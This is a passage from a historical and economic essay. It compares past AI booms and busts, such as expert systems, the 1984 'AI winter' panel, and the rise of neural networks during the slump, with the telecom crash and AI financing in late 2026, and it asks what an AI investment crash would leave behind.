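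The usual explanation for the bust is that people promised too much, customers were disappointed, and funding fell. Haigh tests this explanation by comparing expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and became commercial products at about the same time.

Expert systems and relational databases both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in universities and companies built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities turned these into products. The inventors of both eventually won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Relational databases became standard in large companies, and one of the start-ups, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world, but the market for expert-system software collapsed.

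Haigh attributes the difference to skills, since most companies could not build up the staff they needed to use expert systems well. Companies could also fill a database with records they already kept, such as orders and wages, but an expert-system tool required them to first get knowledge from their specialists. Much of that knowledge came out only when the specialists saw the program make a mistake, and companies had to start again whenever the products or the regulations changed.

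The comparison has a weakness, since Haigh does not show that databases attracted as much hype as expert systems, and no government seems to have treated databases as a matter of national survival. Hype may well have made the boom bigger and the collapse worse, and it probably sold expert systems to many companies that had no suitable use for them. But if the systems had been as easy to maintain as databases, many of those companies would have had less reason to give them up, however unrealistic the original promises were.

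### The 1984 warning

Some researchers had seen trouble coming. In 1984 the main American AI conference, in Austin, Texas, held a panel discussion called "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale University chaired it, and the speakers included John McDermott, who built XCON. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), appeared the next year.

Drew McDermott opened with a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse when its vehicles failed to move, the Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", by analogy with nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would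 follow a nuclear war.

Drew McDermott thought neither the worst case nor a milder version of an "AI winter" was very likely, though he wanted researchers to guard against one. He did not claim to have invented the phrase.

Nobody on the panel used the phrase "chain reaction" or set out the theory that a common account attributes to Marvin Minsky and the Yale researcher Roger Schank. In that account, the two warned the meeting of a chain reaction in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, and finally end serious research. Schank was on the panel, and he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Minsky was not on the panel, and his name came up only because another speaker, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, had met him at a seminar in New York state that week.

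Schank feared that companies' disappointment with AI would spread to the government. Large firms such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, and many of the people in them had little training beyond an AI textbook. When these groups produced less than expected, he thought, company presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department. Many companies did lack the skills and gave up, but there is less sign that their presidents complained to the Defense Department. DARPA had its own reasons for cutting AI, including failed projects, a tighter budget and a new manager who preferred other research.

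The DARPA official on the panel, Ron Ohlander, expected some machine makers and expert-system companies to fail, and some did. He also expected government funding to continue and perhaps grow. Someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had cut its speech research sharply in the 1970s. Ohlander thought the agency had done so in favour of newer interests, but he put the chances of this happening again at "nil", partly because the agency's director was an enthusiastic supporter. Three years later, under different management, DARPA began moving money from AI to newer interests.

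B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. Useful techniques would become ordinary products, containing perhaps 10% AI, and researchers would return to research. His prediction was a fair description of 1989, at least for the mainframe tools. He also criticised the belief that expert systems needed only more rules and faster machines, which was close to the assumption behind the Strategic Computing Initiative.

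John McDermott doubted that disappointment would drive customers away. He thought that people who had expected too much would become better informed instead. When a member of the audience complained of seeing no successful systems apart from XCON, he named several others but admitted that he did not know how much money they saved. He said the list would be much longer in a few years, and he was right. By early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred large or mid-sized systems in use and several thousand smaller ones. Gill's results also give him some support, because most of the systems that fell out of use had done their job, but customers still abandoned them.

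Haigh overstates the collapse when he writes that by the end of the decade Drew McDermott's worst case was happening "just as described". DARPA did cancel its vehicle within the scenario's five years, but not every start-up failed, Texas Instruments was still selling expert-system services in 1990, and some government money continued. Still, McDermott was too hopeful in believing that even a milder version was unlikely.

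The warning does not seem to have moderated the boom. Start-ups and government programmes carried on, and the sellers ran into trouble only when customers bought too little. The speakers also did not agree on a remedy. Schank wanted more people to do basic science, though he had recently started a company. Ohlander doubted that anyone could do much, because "we're pretty much riding the whirlwind".

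The warning may have encouraged some people to choose their words more carefully. One audience member, from one of America's 50 largest companies, said his four-person AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and call its products "knowledge systems". But he had introduced himself as "probably one of the few business people still here", which suggests that few of the people paying for the boom heard the discussion.

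## Neural networks and statistical methods during the slump

Between 1987 and 2012, when AI was out of favour, researchers developed many of the neural-network and statistical methods behind the present AI boom. The slump may have delayed these methods, helped them or made little difference.

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. But Haigh saw no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers.

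Academic work also picked up well before investment did. AI Index (2017), a survey of the field based at Stanford University, found that AI publishing and enrolment in Stanford's introductory courses grew steadily from 2000. Investors began to show interest around 2010.

### IBM's speech and translation research

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972. Jelinek (2009), who took charge of the group that summer, recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. IBM started the group because speech recognition would use a lot of computing power.

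Most language researchers at the time were trying to give computers grammar and knowledge. Jelinek's group treated speech as a problem of probability. Given a recording A, its program looked for the sentence W with the highest value of

P(A|W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of those sounds if the speaker says W. The second is the probability that a speaker would say W. If a recording could be either "two ice creams" or "two I screams", the second term is higher for "two ice creams".

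The group estimated the second term by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. Many valid sequences never appeared there, and a count of zero would have ruled them out, so the program also used the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

Text that a computer could read was scarce. *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013) describes how the group considered using IBM manuals and also paid typists to copy out children's books, but both used too many different words for a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Patents on lasers had a small enough vocabulary. Later the group got 100 million words of legal testimony, which IBM had typed up while defending itself against an antitrust suit.

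By 1984 IBM had a speech recognition system with a 5,000-word vocabulary. It worked only if speakers paused between words and had first trained it on their own voices. Jelinek recalled that he promised IBM's managers it would run almost in real time, and that it did. Haigh writes that a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence, so Jelinek and Haigh may be describing different versions.

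In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation from French to English. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, to estimate which English words tend to go with which French ones. None of the researchers spoke French. A reviewer of the group's paper for a 1988 conference objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek remembered the paper being rejected, but the conference accepted it.

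Brown and Mercer's program at IBM took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence. IBM was doing badly, and its head of computer science called the translation work a luxury. They feared he would cut it next, until DARPA gave them a three-year contract.

In 1987 Jelinek also asked Jack Schwartz, who was cutting DARPA's spending on AI, for a large shared collection of American text. Schwartz agreed at once, and this led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies such collections to researchers. So at least some of the work that later succeeded gained a sponsor during the slump.

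The translation program, Candide, was promising but not yet very good. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, thought it had done better than many sceptics expected, though not as well as Systran, the older commercial program. That year Peter Brown and Robert Mercer left for a hedge fund that offered them 50% more pay. At least ten members of Jelinek's group eventually worked there.

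Others continued the work, and statistical methods had become mainstream in language research by about 1992. By the end of the decade, people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer. Brown paid no attention to the field for 20 years. In 2013 his daughter told him she was using Google Translate at work, and he was shocked by how good it had become.

### The Bell Labs digit reader

Neural networks with several layers of weights can recognise more complicated patterns than those with one, but for years nobody had an efficient way to train them. Changing one weight in the middle can affect the output in complex ways. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation. The program measures the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating whether raising each weight would increase or reduce the error.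 It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with another example.

Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, was already working on recognizing handwritten digits when Yann LeCun joined in 1988, after a year with Hinton in Toronto. The US Postal Service supplied the examples because it wanted machines to read ZIP codes. LeCun developed networks that could learn useful visual features, such as edges, with less human guidance.

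In 1996 NCR built the Bell Labs digit reader into its cheque-processing machines. At one point the system read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. A neural network was thus in wide commercial use while attendance at AI conferences was still falling.

These networks failed on larger and more complex pictures. A version that LeCun described in 1998 had only 60,000 weights, and even that was slow to improve. According to an article on Hugging Face, the code-sharing site, testing one change to the design on 60,000 examples could take three weeks. At that rate, a researcher with one computer could test about 17 changes a year. Researchers saved time by comparing designs on small samples, but the design that did best on a sample was not always the best on the full set.

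Many researchers moved to other statistical methods. The Understanding AI article says that its writer took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks had become a backwater.

### Toronto, Montreal and the 2012 result

Hinton had left the United States for the University of Toronto in 1987 because he objected to computer scientists working on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. According to Galanos in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, Hinton also wanted to avoid relying on DARPA for money. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on the cheque reader, built up a group in Montreal. Jürgen Schmidhuber led another in Lugano, Switzerland, and LeCun later moved to New York University. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which has substantial public funding, began a programme under Hinton that brought him together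 with LeCun and Bengio.

The breakthrough needed better chips, and the computer games industry had paid for them. Games require many simple calculations at once, so Nvidia sold graphics processing units (GPUs) that could do them in parallel. In 2006 it released CUDA, software that let programmers use GPUs for other purposes. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple calculations that can run in parallel.

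In 2009 Hinton's group used GPUs to train a network to recognise speech. That year he also took the approach to Microsoft for a summer project. Within months, he and two students there matched a system that a large company had worked on for more than a decade. Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who began ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at Princeton in 2007. She planned to find pictures with Google and pay students to check them, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, cut the time to two years. The project nearly used up her laboratory's money. The collection grew to 14 million pictures in about 22,000 categories.

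Few people paid much attention, so Li set up a yearly contest with 1.4 million of the pictures. Other statistical methods won in 2010 and 2011 with only small improvements. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million weights that they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the pictures. The runner-up's error rate was more than ten percentage points higher.

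AlexNet closely resembled LeCun's networks of the 1990s but had 1,000 times as many weights as his 1998 version. Within months Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed.

### Work under other names

Much of this research was not called "AI". IBM did not classify Jelinek's work as AI, although DARPA had classified its own speech research that way in the 1970s. Neural-network specialists preferred terms such as "machine learning", "pattern recognition" and later "deep learning". Companies still sold the old rule-based approach in the 1990s, but they called it "business logic".

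Galanos found a similar change inside DARPA. A proposal to extend its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1990 to 1995 replaced the goal of "machine intelligence" with "software". DARPA's 1988 study of neural networks also treated them as separate from AI.

The slump gave people a reason to avoid the term "AI", but many neural-network researchers had never felt welcome in the field. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not mention "AI" in their 1986 paper, even though the boom was at its height and the label was still an advantage. The leading AI researchers had defined their subject around symbols and rules, and their textbooks left out neural networks. As late as 2011, when the chair of Europe's main AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to help select its papers, few were interested.

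The renaming makes the field look less active during the slump than it was. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) compares published charts of AI's history and finds that they generally show a winter during the most active years of the Semantic Web, an effort to make web pages meaningful to computers. But renaming probably does not explain all of the fall in attendance. Haigh's total for the recovery includes specialised conferences on robots, vision and neural networks, yet it did not return to the 1986 level until the early 2010s.

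### Did the bust make room for new ideas?

Haigh thinks AI became more varied as people lost faith in expert systems. Robots modelled on insects and programs that imitated evolution attracted interest. Teaching changed too. A popular 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. The 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which soon became the standard, gave them a chapter and paid special attention to probability.

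DARPA's support for IBM fits this explanation, since an official who doubted conventional AI was willing to fund an alternative. The bust may have helped neural networks and statistical methods to spread, but work on both had begun before it. IBM's speech group dated from 1972, Bell Labs began its digit work in the mid-1980s, and backpropagation became popular in 1986.

Neural networks lost ground again in the late 1990s and 2000s, after the expert-systems companies had failed, which suggests that rivalry with expert systems had not been their main problem. Researchers turned to other statistical methods that seemed to work better with the computers and data they had.

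### What lost grants and students may have cost

The number of discoveries the slump prevented is hard to estimate. A student who could not get a place in 1992 might have solved an important problem in 1998, or might have spent six years improving expert systems.

Unstable gradients are one example of a technical problem that more researchers could have worked on. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) includes them among the mathematical barriers that helped to make AI vulnerable to winters, though it does not treat such barriers as a sufficient cause. Backpropagation uses a signal called a gradient to adjust each weight in a network. As the signal passes back through a layer, the program multiplies it by the slope of a mathematical function. For the S-shaped function that many networks used, the slope is never more than 0.25. After ten layers, this factor alone can shrink the signal to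 about a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰), so the early layers hardly learn.

Part of the solution was to use functions that do not flatten out and to choose the starting weights more carefully. These changes required almost no extra resources, so a larger field might well have found them sooner. But researchers still had to test each idea, and slow computers limited how many they could try.

The cuts also did not affect much of the most important work. IBM and Bell Labs paid for their own projects, and Hinton was in Canada. The most obvious loss of talent, from IBM's translation group, happened because a hedge fund paid better. Li's project was short of money, but it took only two years after she found Mechanical Turk, so with a bigger grant she could not have finished much sooner unless she had started earlier.

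### Whether computing power and data set the date

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that the main limit on AI over the past 70 years was how much computing a dollar could buy. Frank Rosenblatt built a simple neural network in the 1950s and was discussing deeper ones by 1962. In 1990, two researchers reviewing 30 years of the field wrote that slow computers were keeping networks small. MIT FutureTech estimates that training a model like Claude Opus would have cost $12 billion in 2012, compared with about $105 million in 2026.

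That estimate explains why nobody had today's models in 2012, but it does little to explain the timing of AlexNet, which needed only two gaming cards. For a project that small, a funder could have bought more of the older, slower machines instead of waiting for better ones.

By a rough calculation, more money could have saved years of waiting for faster chips. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found that before 2010 the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every 20 months, in line with the improvement in chips. At that rate, a budget ten times as large buys the same computing power about five and a half years earlier, and a budget 100 times as large buys it 11 years earlier, which for AlexNet would have meant 2001. The true cost of an early start was probably higher, because GPUs trained networks hundreds of times faster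 than ordinary processors and CUDA did not exist until 2006.

Money could not so easily have replaced the data, because Li depended on photographs that people had put on the web and on a cheap way to label them. A rich sponsor might have produced something like AlexNet in the mid-2000s, but it is hard to see how anyone could have in the early 1990s. If so, the slump delayed the image-recognition breakthrough by a few years at most. The forum post *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* offers only one suggestion for what would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, which is encouraging large organisations to keep improving shared hardware and software.

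The timing of other successes supports this view. Within a few years of CUDA's release, neural networks did unusually well at recognising speech and traffic signs and at screening molecules for possible drugs, as one would expect if researchers had been waiting for the same equipment. But the groups also read each other's papers, so one success may have encouraged the next.

After 2010 the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, or fourfold each year, compared with about 1.5-fold before. Part of this growth came from an overhang of chips and data that had built up while AI was out of fashion. Gamers had kept buying better chips and web users had kept posting photographs, and the shortage of money for AI research slowed neither.

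### South Korea's boom during the slump

To separate these explanations, a historian would need to compare laboratories with similar computers and data but different funding. Individual grant records would also show whether money and people moved from expert systems to neural networks. Conference totals and personal memories are too crude for this, but South Korea offers a partial comparison because AI grew there while it shrank in the United States.

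*Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018) traces the growth of this research to researchers who came home from the United States around 1985. They had seen American enthusiasm turn to disappointment, and they gave public lectures warning against hype. The government and industry both funded their work. The researchers wanted ordinary Koreans to use computers without learning English, so they concentrated on programs that could read handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet.

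Hangul combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into blocks, many of which look alike. Existing methods recognized these blocks poorly, and by the early 1990s some researchers had turned to neural networks. One of them, Lee Yil-Byung, designed a network inspired by the optic nerve and named it after the king who invented Hangul. In 1994 South Korea hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing, where people from 20 countries presented 300 papers.

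These researchers had growing support and were enthusiastic about neural networks, but they had no breakthrough like AlexNet. Lee blamed ordinary computers, which could not do enough calculations in parallel. His explanation supports the view that computing power determined when the breakthrough came. Neural networks became popular in South Korea without a local collapse of expert systems, although disappointment abroad had made Korean researchers more willing to look for alternatives.

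The comparison has serious limits. South Korea only began making computers in the early 1980s, so its AI research started from almost nothing, and a few years of growth could not replace what larger countries had cut. Shin's publication counts cover anything with the keywords "brain" or "neuro", so they probably include some medical research. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* also describes ups and downs in the country's AI research, so the good years did not last indefinitely.

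## The dot-com bubble and what an investment bust leaves behind

From about 1996 to 2000, investors put huge sums into internet companies and the networks that were supposed to carry their traffic. In the United States, venture capital funds, which back young private companies, invested more than $100 billion in 2000 and about a fifth of that in 2002. The Nasdaq, the stock index that includes most technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

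In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, the economist Wang estimated that there were 7,000 to 10,000 substantial new "dot-coms", companies that did business only through a website. They failed less often than people remember. Researchers whose article CIO Index reposted found that 48% of a random sample of companies that had sought venture capital in 1999 survived for five years. Most people they asked had guessed that around 90% of dot-coms failed. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, found that dot-coms survived at least as often as companies in other new industries.

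Telecoms companies are a closer parallel to today's AI data centres, because they borrowed heavily to build expensive equipment before they had the customers for it. By October 2002 the industry had lost half a million jobs and $2 trillion in American market value, according to a BusinessWeek article in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Government Role in Promoting the Future of the Telecommunications Industry* (2006).

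### Too much fibre

Telecoms companies had planned for internet traffic to double every three months, which would be a 16-fold increase every year. In fact it was doubling about once a year, as the mathematician Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, showed. The companies also assumed that all their traffic would grow as fast as the internet. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Private data lines took up 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and voice calls took up the other 45% and were growing by 10% a year. Over four years, those rates give

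0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

so total demand should have grown about fourfold by the end of 2001, and it did.

Over the same four years, companies increased the total length of long-distance fibre about fivefold. New equipment also let each strand carry about 100 times as much data by sending many colours of light down it at once. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. If supply had matched demand in 1997, potential capacity was now 125 times demand. Even if all traffic had then doubled every year, it would have taken about seven years to catch up.

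Reports of the glut often gave alarming figures that exaggerated the waste. BusinessWeek found that only 1% to 2% of potential long-distance capacity in North America and Europe was in use. But Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* pointed out that fibre is only a small part of the cost of a network. A company that is already paying to dig up a road may sensibly bury far more strands than it needs and leave the spare ones "dark", without the costly equipment that sends light through them. The networks in operation were running at about 35% of capacity, which was low but much less extreme.

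The consulting firm TeleChoice called the fibre glut largely a myth. Its study, reported by eWeek in September 2001, found that 63% of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. But TeleChoice had worked with the network owners, who had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it probably counted only fibre that already had equipment attached.

Prices are better evidence, since companies with scarce capacity would not have needed to cut them. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to *Beyond the Turmoil* (Gerena). *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reported that the research firm TeleGeography had found that prices between major cities in the United States and Europe fell by about 70% a year for three years. Compounded, that is a fall of about 97%.

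### Who used the cheap networks

Many fibre owners went bankrupt, which cancelled much of their debt but left the fibre in the ground. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, had liabilities of $12 billion and expected to leave bankruptcy with $200 million in debt. At an interest rate of 8%, its yearly payments would have dropped from $960 million to $16 million. It could then make a profit at prices that would previously have bankrupted it.

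Other companies expanded by renting or buying capacity cheaply. US LEC, a telephone company in North Carolina, rented lines to reach new places and moved customers onto its own network once it had enough of them. Robert Atkinson of Columbia University told Gerena that buyers could get the assets of bankrupt companies for "one cent on the dollar". By 2005 Google was reportedly looking for dark fibre. YouTube started that year and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and both needed cheap bandwidth.

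The bust does not seem to have slowed the internet's spread much. The International Telecommunication Union counted about 400 million users worldwide in 2000 and about 1 billion in 2005. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from 3% to about 30% over the same period. In the autumn of 2002, in the middle of the slump, traffic at the core of American networks was still growing by 85% a year.

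Broadband might have spread faster still if investors had kept paying for local lines. Most of the surplus was on long routes between cities, which did not help households whose street had only old telephone wire. Telecoms companies were cutting capital spending by up to two-thirds. Teligent, which used rooftop antennas to connect buildings, ran out of money before it finished its network. One consultant told Gerena that 96% of rural areas had no affordable high-speed access. The crash was only part of the reason, since new companies had also avoided rural customers during the boom.

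### Perez's theory of useful bubbles

The economist Carlota Perez thinks this kind of bubble is a normal part of technological change. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five revolutions since the 1770s, based in turn on mechanised factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and computers and telecommunications. Each lasts about half a century.

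In the first half, which Perez calls installation, investors hope for quick profits and pay for far more infrastructure than customers yet need. The frenzy ends in a crash, followed by a turning point in which governments write new rules for finance, and industry adjusts to the new technology. In the second half, deployment, ordinary businesses take the lead from speculators and the technology spreads through the whole economy. On this theory, investors lose money on infrastructure that society needed anyway, as they did in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s.

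The telecoms bust fits the first half of the theory well, since cautious investors would probably not have paid for a 500-fold increase in capacity. The second half is less convincing, because the internet was spreading quickly before, during and after the crash. Cars raise the same problem. When Wall Street crashed in 1929, Americans already owned about 23 million of them, in a country with about 30 million households. Cheap assets can help a technology to spread, but people often adopt it without waiting for a crash.

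Perez also has only five cases, and the start and end of a period are not always obvious. Under her theory, the crash of 2000 should have led to deployment, but a much worse financial crisis came in 2008. Perez responded in 2009 by treating the two as a single "double bubble". That may be right, but it would have been little help to someone trying to predict in 2001 what would come next.

Infrastructure can also be built without a bubble. At the Senate hearing in 2002, the committee's chairman, Ernest Hollings, mentioned rural electrification and the interstate highways, which the US government helped to build. If a government can pay for the same infrastructure at a steadier pace, the bubble was an expensive way to get it.

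### What investors fund when money is plentiful

Booms also change which companies get started. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) studied 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, following them until the end of 2010. They compared start-ups first funded in busy quarters, when investors backed unusually many new companies for the period, with those first funded in quieter ones.

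| | Busy quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Reached the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on reaching the market | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that reached the stock market. Among these, the companies funded during booms were worth more and produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often. If investors had simply lowered their standards during booms, the successes should have been worse as well as rarer. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors take bigger risks on newer ideas when money is plentiful.

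Part of the difference in value comes from the high share prices of the bubble years. When the researchers compared companies that reached the market in the same year, and allowed for industry, revenue and other differences, a start-up from a fairly busy quarter was worth about $54 million more than one from a fairly quiet quarter, or about 17% of the overall average of $311 million. This gain may not make up for the smaller share of companies that reached the market. The researchers suspect that only experienced investors made money from their riskier bets.

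To test whether plentiful money makes investors bolder or merely follows good ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at buyout funds, which buy established companies rather than start-ups. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so buyout and venture funds tend to receive more money at the same time. The researchers used the money buyout funds had raised 15 months to two years earlier to predict how many start-ups venture funds would back. This isolates increases in venture capital that probably had nothing to do with new inventions. The effects became larger, which suggests that money itself makes investors bolder. But the test would fail if something else, such as a lasting change in investors' appetite for risk, affected both kinds of fund.

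The link between busy quarters and failure was less than half as strong without start-ups from the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000, but it was still clear. If the pattern holds for AI, a crash would do the most harm to companies trying unusual approaches, and investors would favour safer products based on methods that already work.

### How often technologies follow the hype cycle

Perez describes whole economies. Gartner, a technology research firm, applies a similar story to single technologies. Its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995 as a curve with five stages:

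1. A breakthrough attracts attention.
2. Expectations rise to a peak that the technology cannot justify.
3. Disappointment sets in, and expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment".
4. People gradually learn what the technology is good for.
5. Use becomes widespread, and expectations settle at a realistic level.

Every year Gartner publishes a chart on which its analysts place new technologies along the curve. Outsiders cannot easily check these placements because they depend on the analysts' judgement and the height of the curve has no units.

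The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then followed the curve roughly as expected. More than 50 appeared for only a single year. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that reach the trough never recover.

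The curve seems more reliable than this because people remember the technologies that came back. Suppose 100 technologies fall into the trough and, as The Economist's estimate implies, 40 recover. Someone who looks 20 years later at the technologies in use will find those 40 and may conclude that disappointment is a stage on the way to success. The other 60 will have disappeared from shops and from Gartner's charts. Most histories of hype have this bias, since few people write about products that nobody uses.

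The internet is a popular example of the cycle, but only its share prices and investment followed it. Expert systems peaked and fell but did not recover. A fall in AI share prices would therefore be equally weak evidence for either conclusion, that AI was about to become less useful or that it was on the usual path to success.

### The state of AI finance in late 2026

On 26 November, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. It called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the market was more likely to spread to others (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

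"Circular" refers to deals in which AI companies finance each other. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power. If CoreWeave got into trouble, Nvidia could lose both a customer and an investment.

The financing is opaque partly because much of it does not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. A separate company may borrow to build a data centre, and its lenders rely on a hyperscaler's promise to rent the centre for years. The hyperscalers' debts and such commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, a Chinese-language report on the Bank of England's warning.

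Optimists can point to the hyperscalers' existing profits. In December 2025 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that unlike the dot-coms, the big AI companies had positive cash flows and were "not created on hope", according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England warns AI bubble risk could trigger sharp tech correction*. That difference remains, but it matters less as borrowing grows, and it never applied to every company. By late November 2026, bonds that CoreWeave had issued in April were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar, Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos* reported. CoreWeave's chief executive said its orders were more than enough to cover its debts.

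Investors disagree about how worried to be. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at an investment firm, complained that for three years people had taken every sign of weakness as the end of the boom, only for share prices to reach new highs. He still expected the riskier companies to struggle as interest rates rose. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports his view alongside Gartner's calculation that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return.

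Howard Marks, a veteran investor, found AI harder to judge than the internet had been in 1999 and 2000. Another investor, Anthony Bozza, was alarmed that hedge funds had all made the same bet. Over the summer, AI hardware made up about 40% of the portfolios of Morgan Stanley's hedge-fund clients, according to Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*. Hedge funds can make a fall worse if they all sell at once. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) describes a calmer view, that investors are becoming choosier and the boom could cool without a crash.

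The outcome was still unclear at the start of December. Investors were nervous, but there had been nothing like the collapse after 2000. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 3.1% in November but was still up 7.3% on the year, according to ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic's record share sale had also just gone ahead.

Much depends on how fast customers adopt AI. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that high share prices rest on earnings forecasts, which depend on building the infrastructure, keeping access to finance and getting businesses to use the technology. ANI reported that about two-thirds of executive teams at large American companies discussed AI in their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence that it had made them more productive. The telecoms companies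 misjudged the timing of demand for the internet, which was real but came after their debts fell due.

### What would outlast an AI crash

Much of the money for AI goes on chips, which lose value far faster than fibre. The owner of an old fibre can make it carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end, but the owner of an old chip has to replace the chip itself. MIT FutureTech's estimates for training a model like Claude Opus imply that the price of computing halves about every two years. At that rate, a new chip does about eleven times as much work per dollar of purchase price as one bought seven years earlier. Telecoms companies could leave fibre unused for seven years until demand caught up, but an AI company that left its chips idle that long would find few of them worth using.

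The chips could still be a bargain immediately after a crash. Suppose a bankrupt company sold two-year-old chips for a quarter of what it had paid. If the chips had originally provided half as much computing per dollar as new ones do now, they would provide twice as much at the reduced price. This advantage would shrink as better chips appeared, and older chips also use more electricity for the same work. A crash might therefore create an overhang of cheap computing that lasted a few years at most.

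Other assets would last longer. Data-centre buildings, substations and power lines can remain useful for decades, although newer chips may need more power and stronger cooling than an old building can supply. A trained model does not wear out, and anyone with a copy of its weights can keep using it on whatever suitable hardware is available. Published research methods would also survive. Perez's theory could therefore hold for AI's power supply and knowledge but not for its most expensive equipment.

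### Why a crash would not be a long AI summer

A crash would probably slow the training of stronger models. The fourfold yearly growth in computing power for training has come mostly from higher spending. If developers' budgets stopped growing, computing power would increase only as fast as chips improved, or about 1.4-fold a year at the rate above. A tenfold increase would then take six to seven years instead of less than two.

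However, this slowdown would happen without any agreement on its terms. Lenders would stop funding projects that looked unprofitable, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A laboratory short of cash might cut its safety research and keep working on the model it hoped to sell. It would also have more reason to release finished models quickly.

The slowdown would also be uneven. A hyperscaler with profits from other businesses could keep training, and could buy cheap chips from its bankrupt rivals. Governments might also support the industry. Hollings reminded the Senate hearing that the United States had helped its aircraft, car and chip industries in earlier crises, and suggested that it might need to subsidise faster broadband. A government that saw AI as vital to national security could make a similar case for supporting its own laboratories. Otherwise, development would speed up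 again when investors regained confidence, whether or not anyone had used the time to make AI safer.

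## How the winter metaphor shaped expectations

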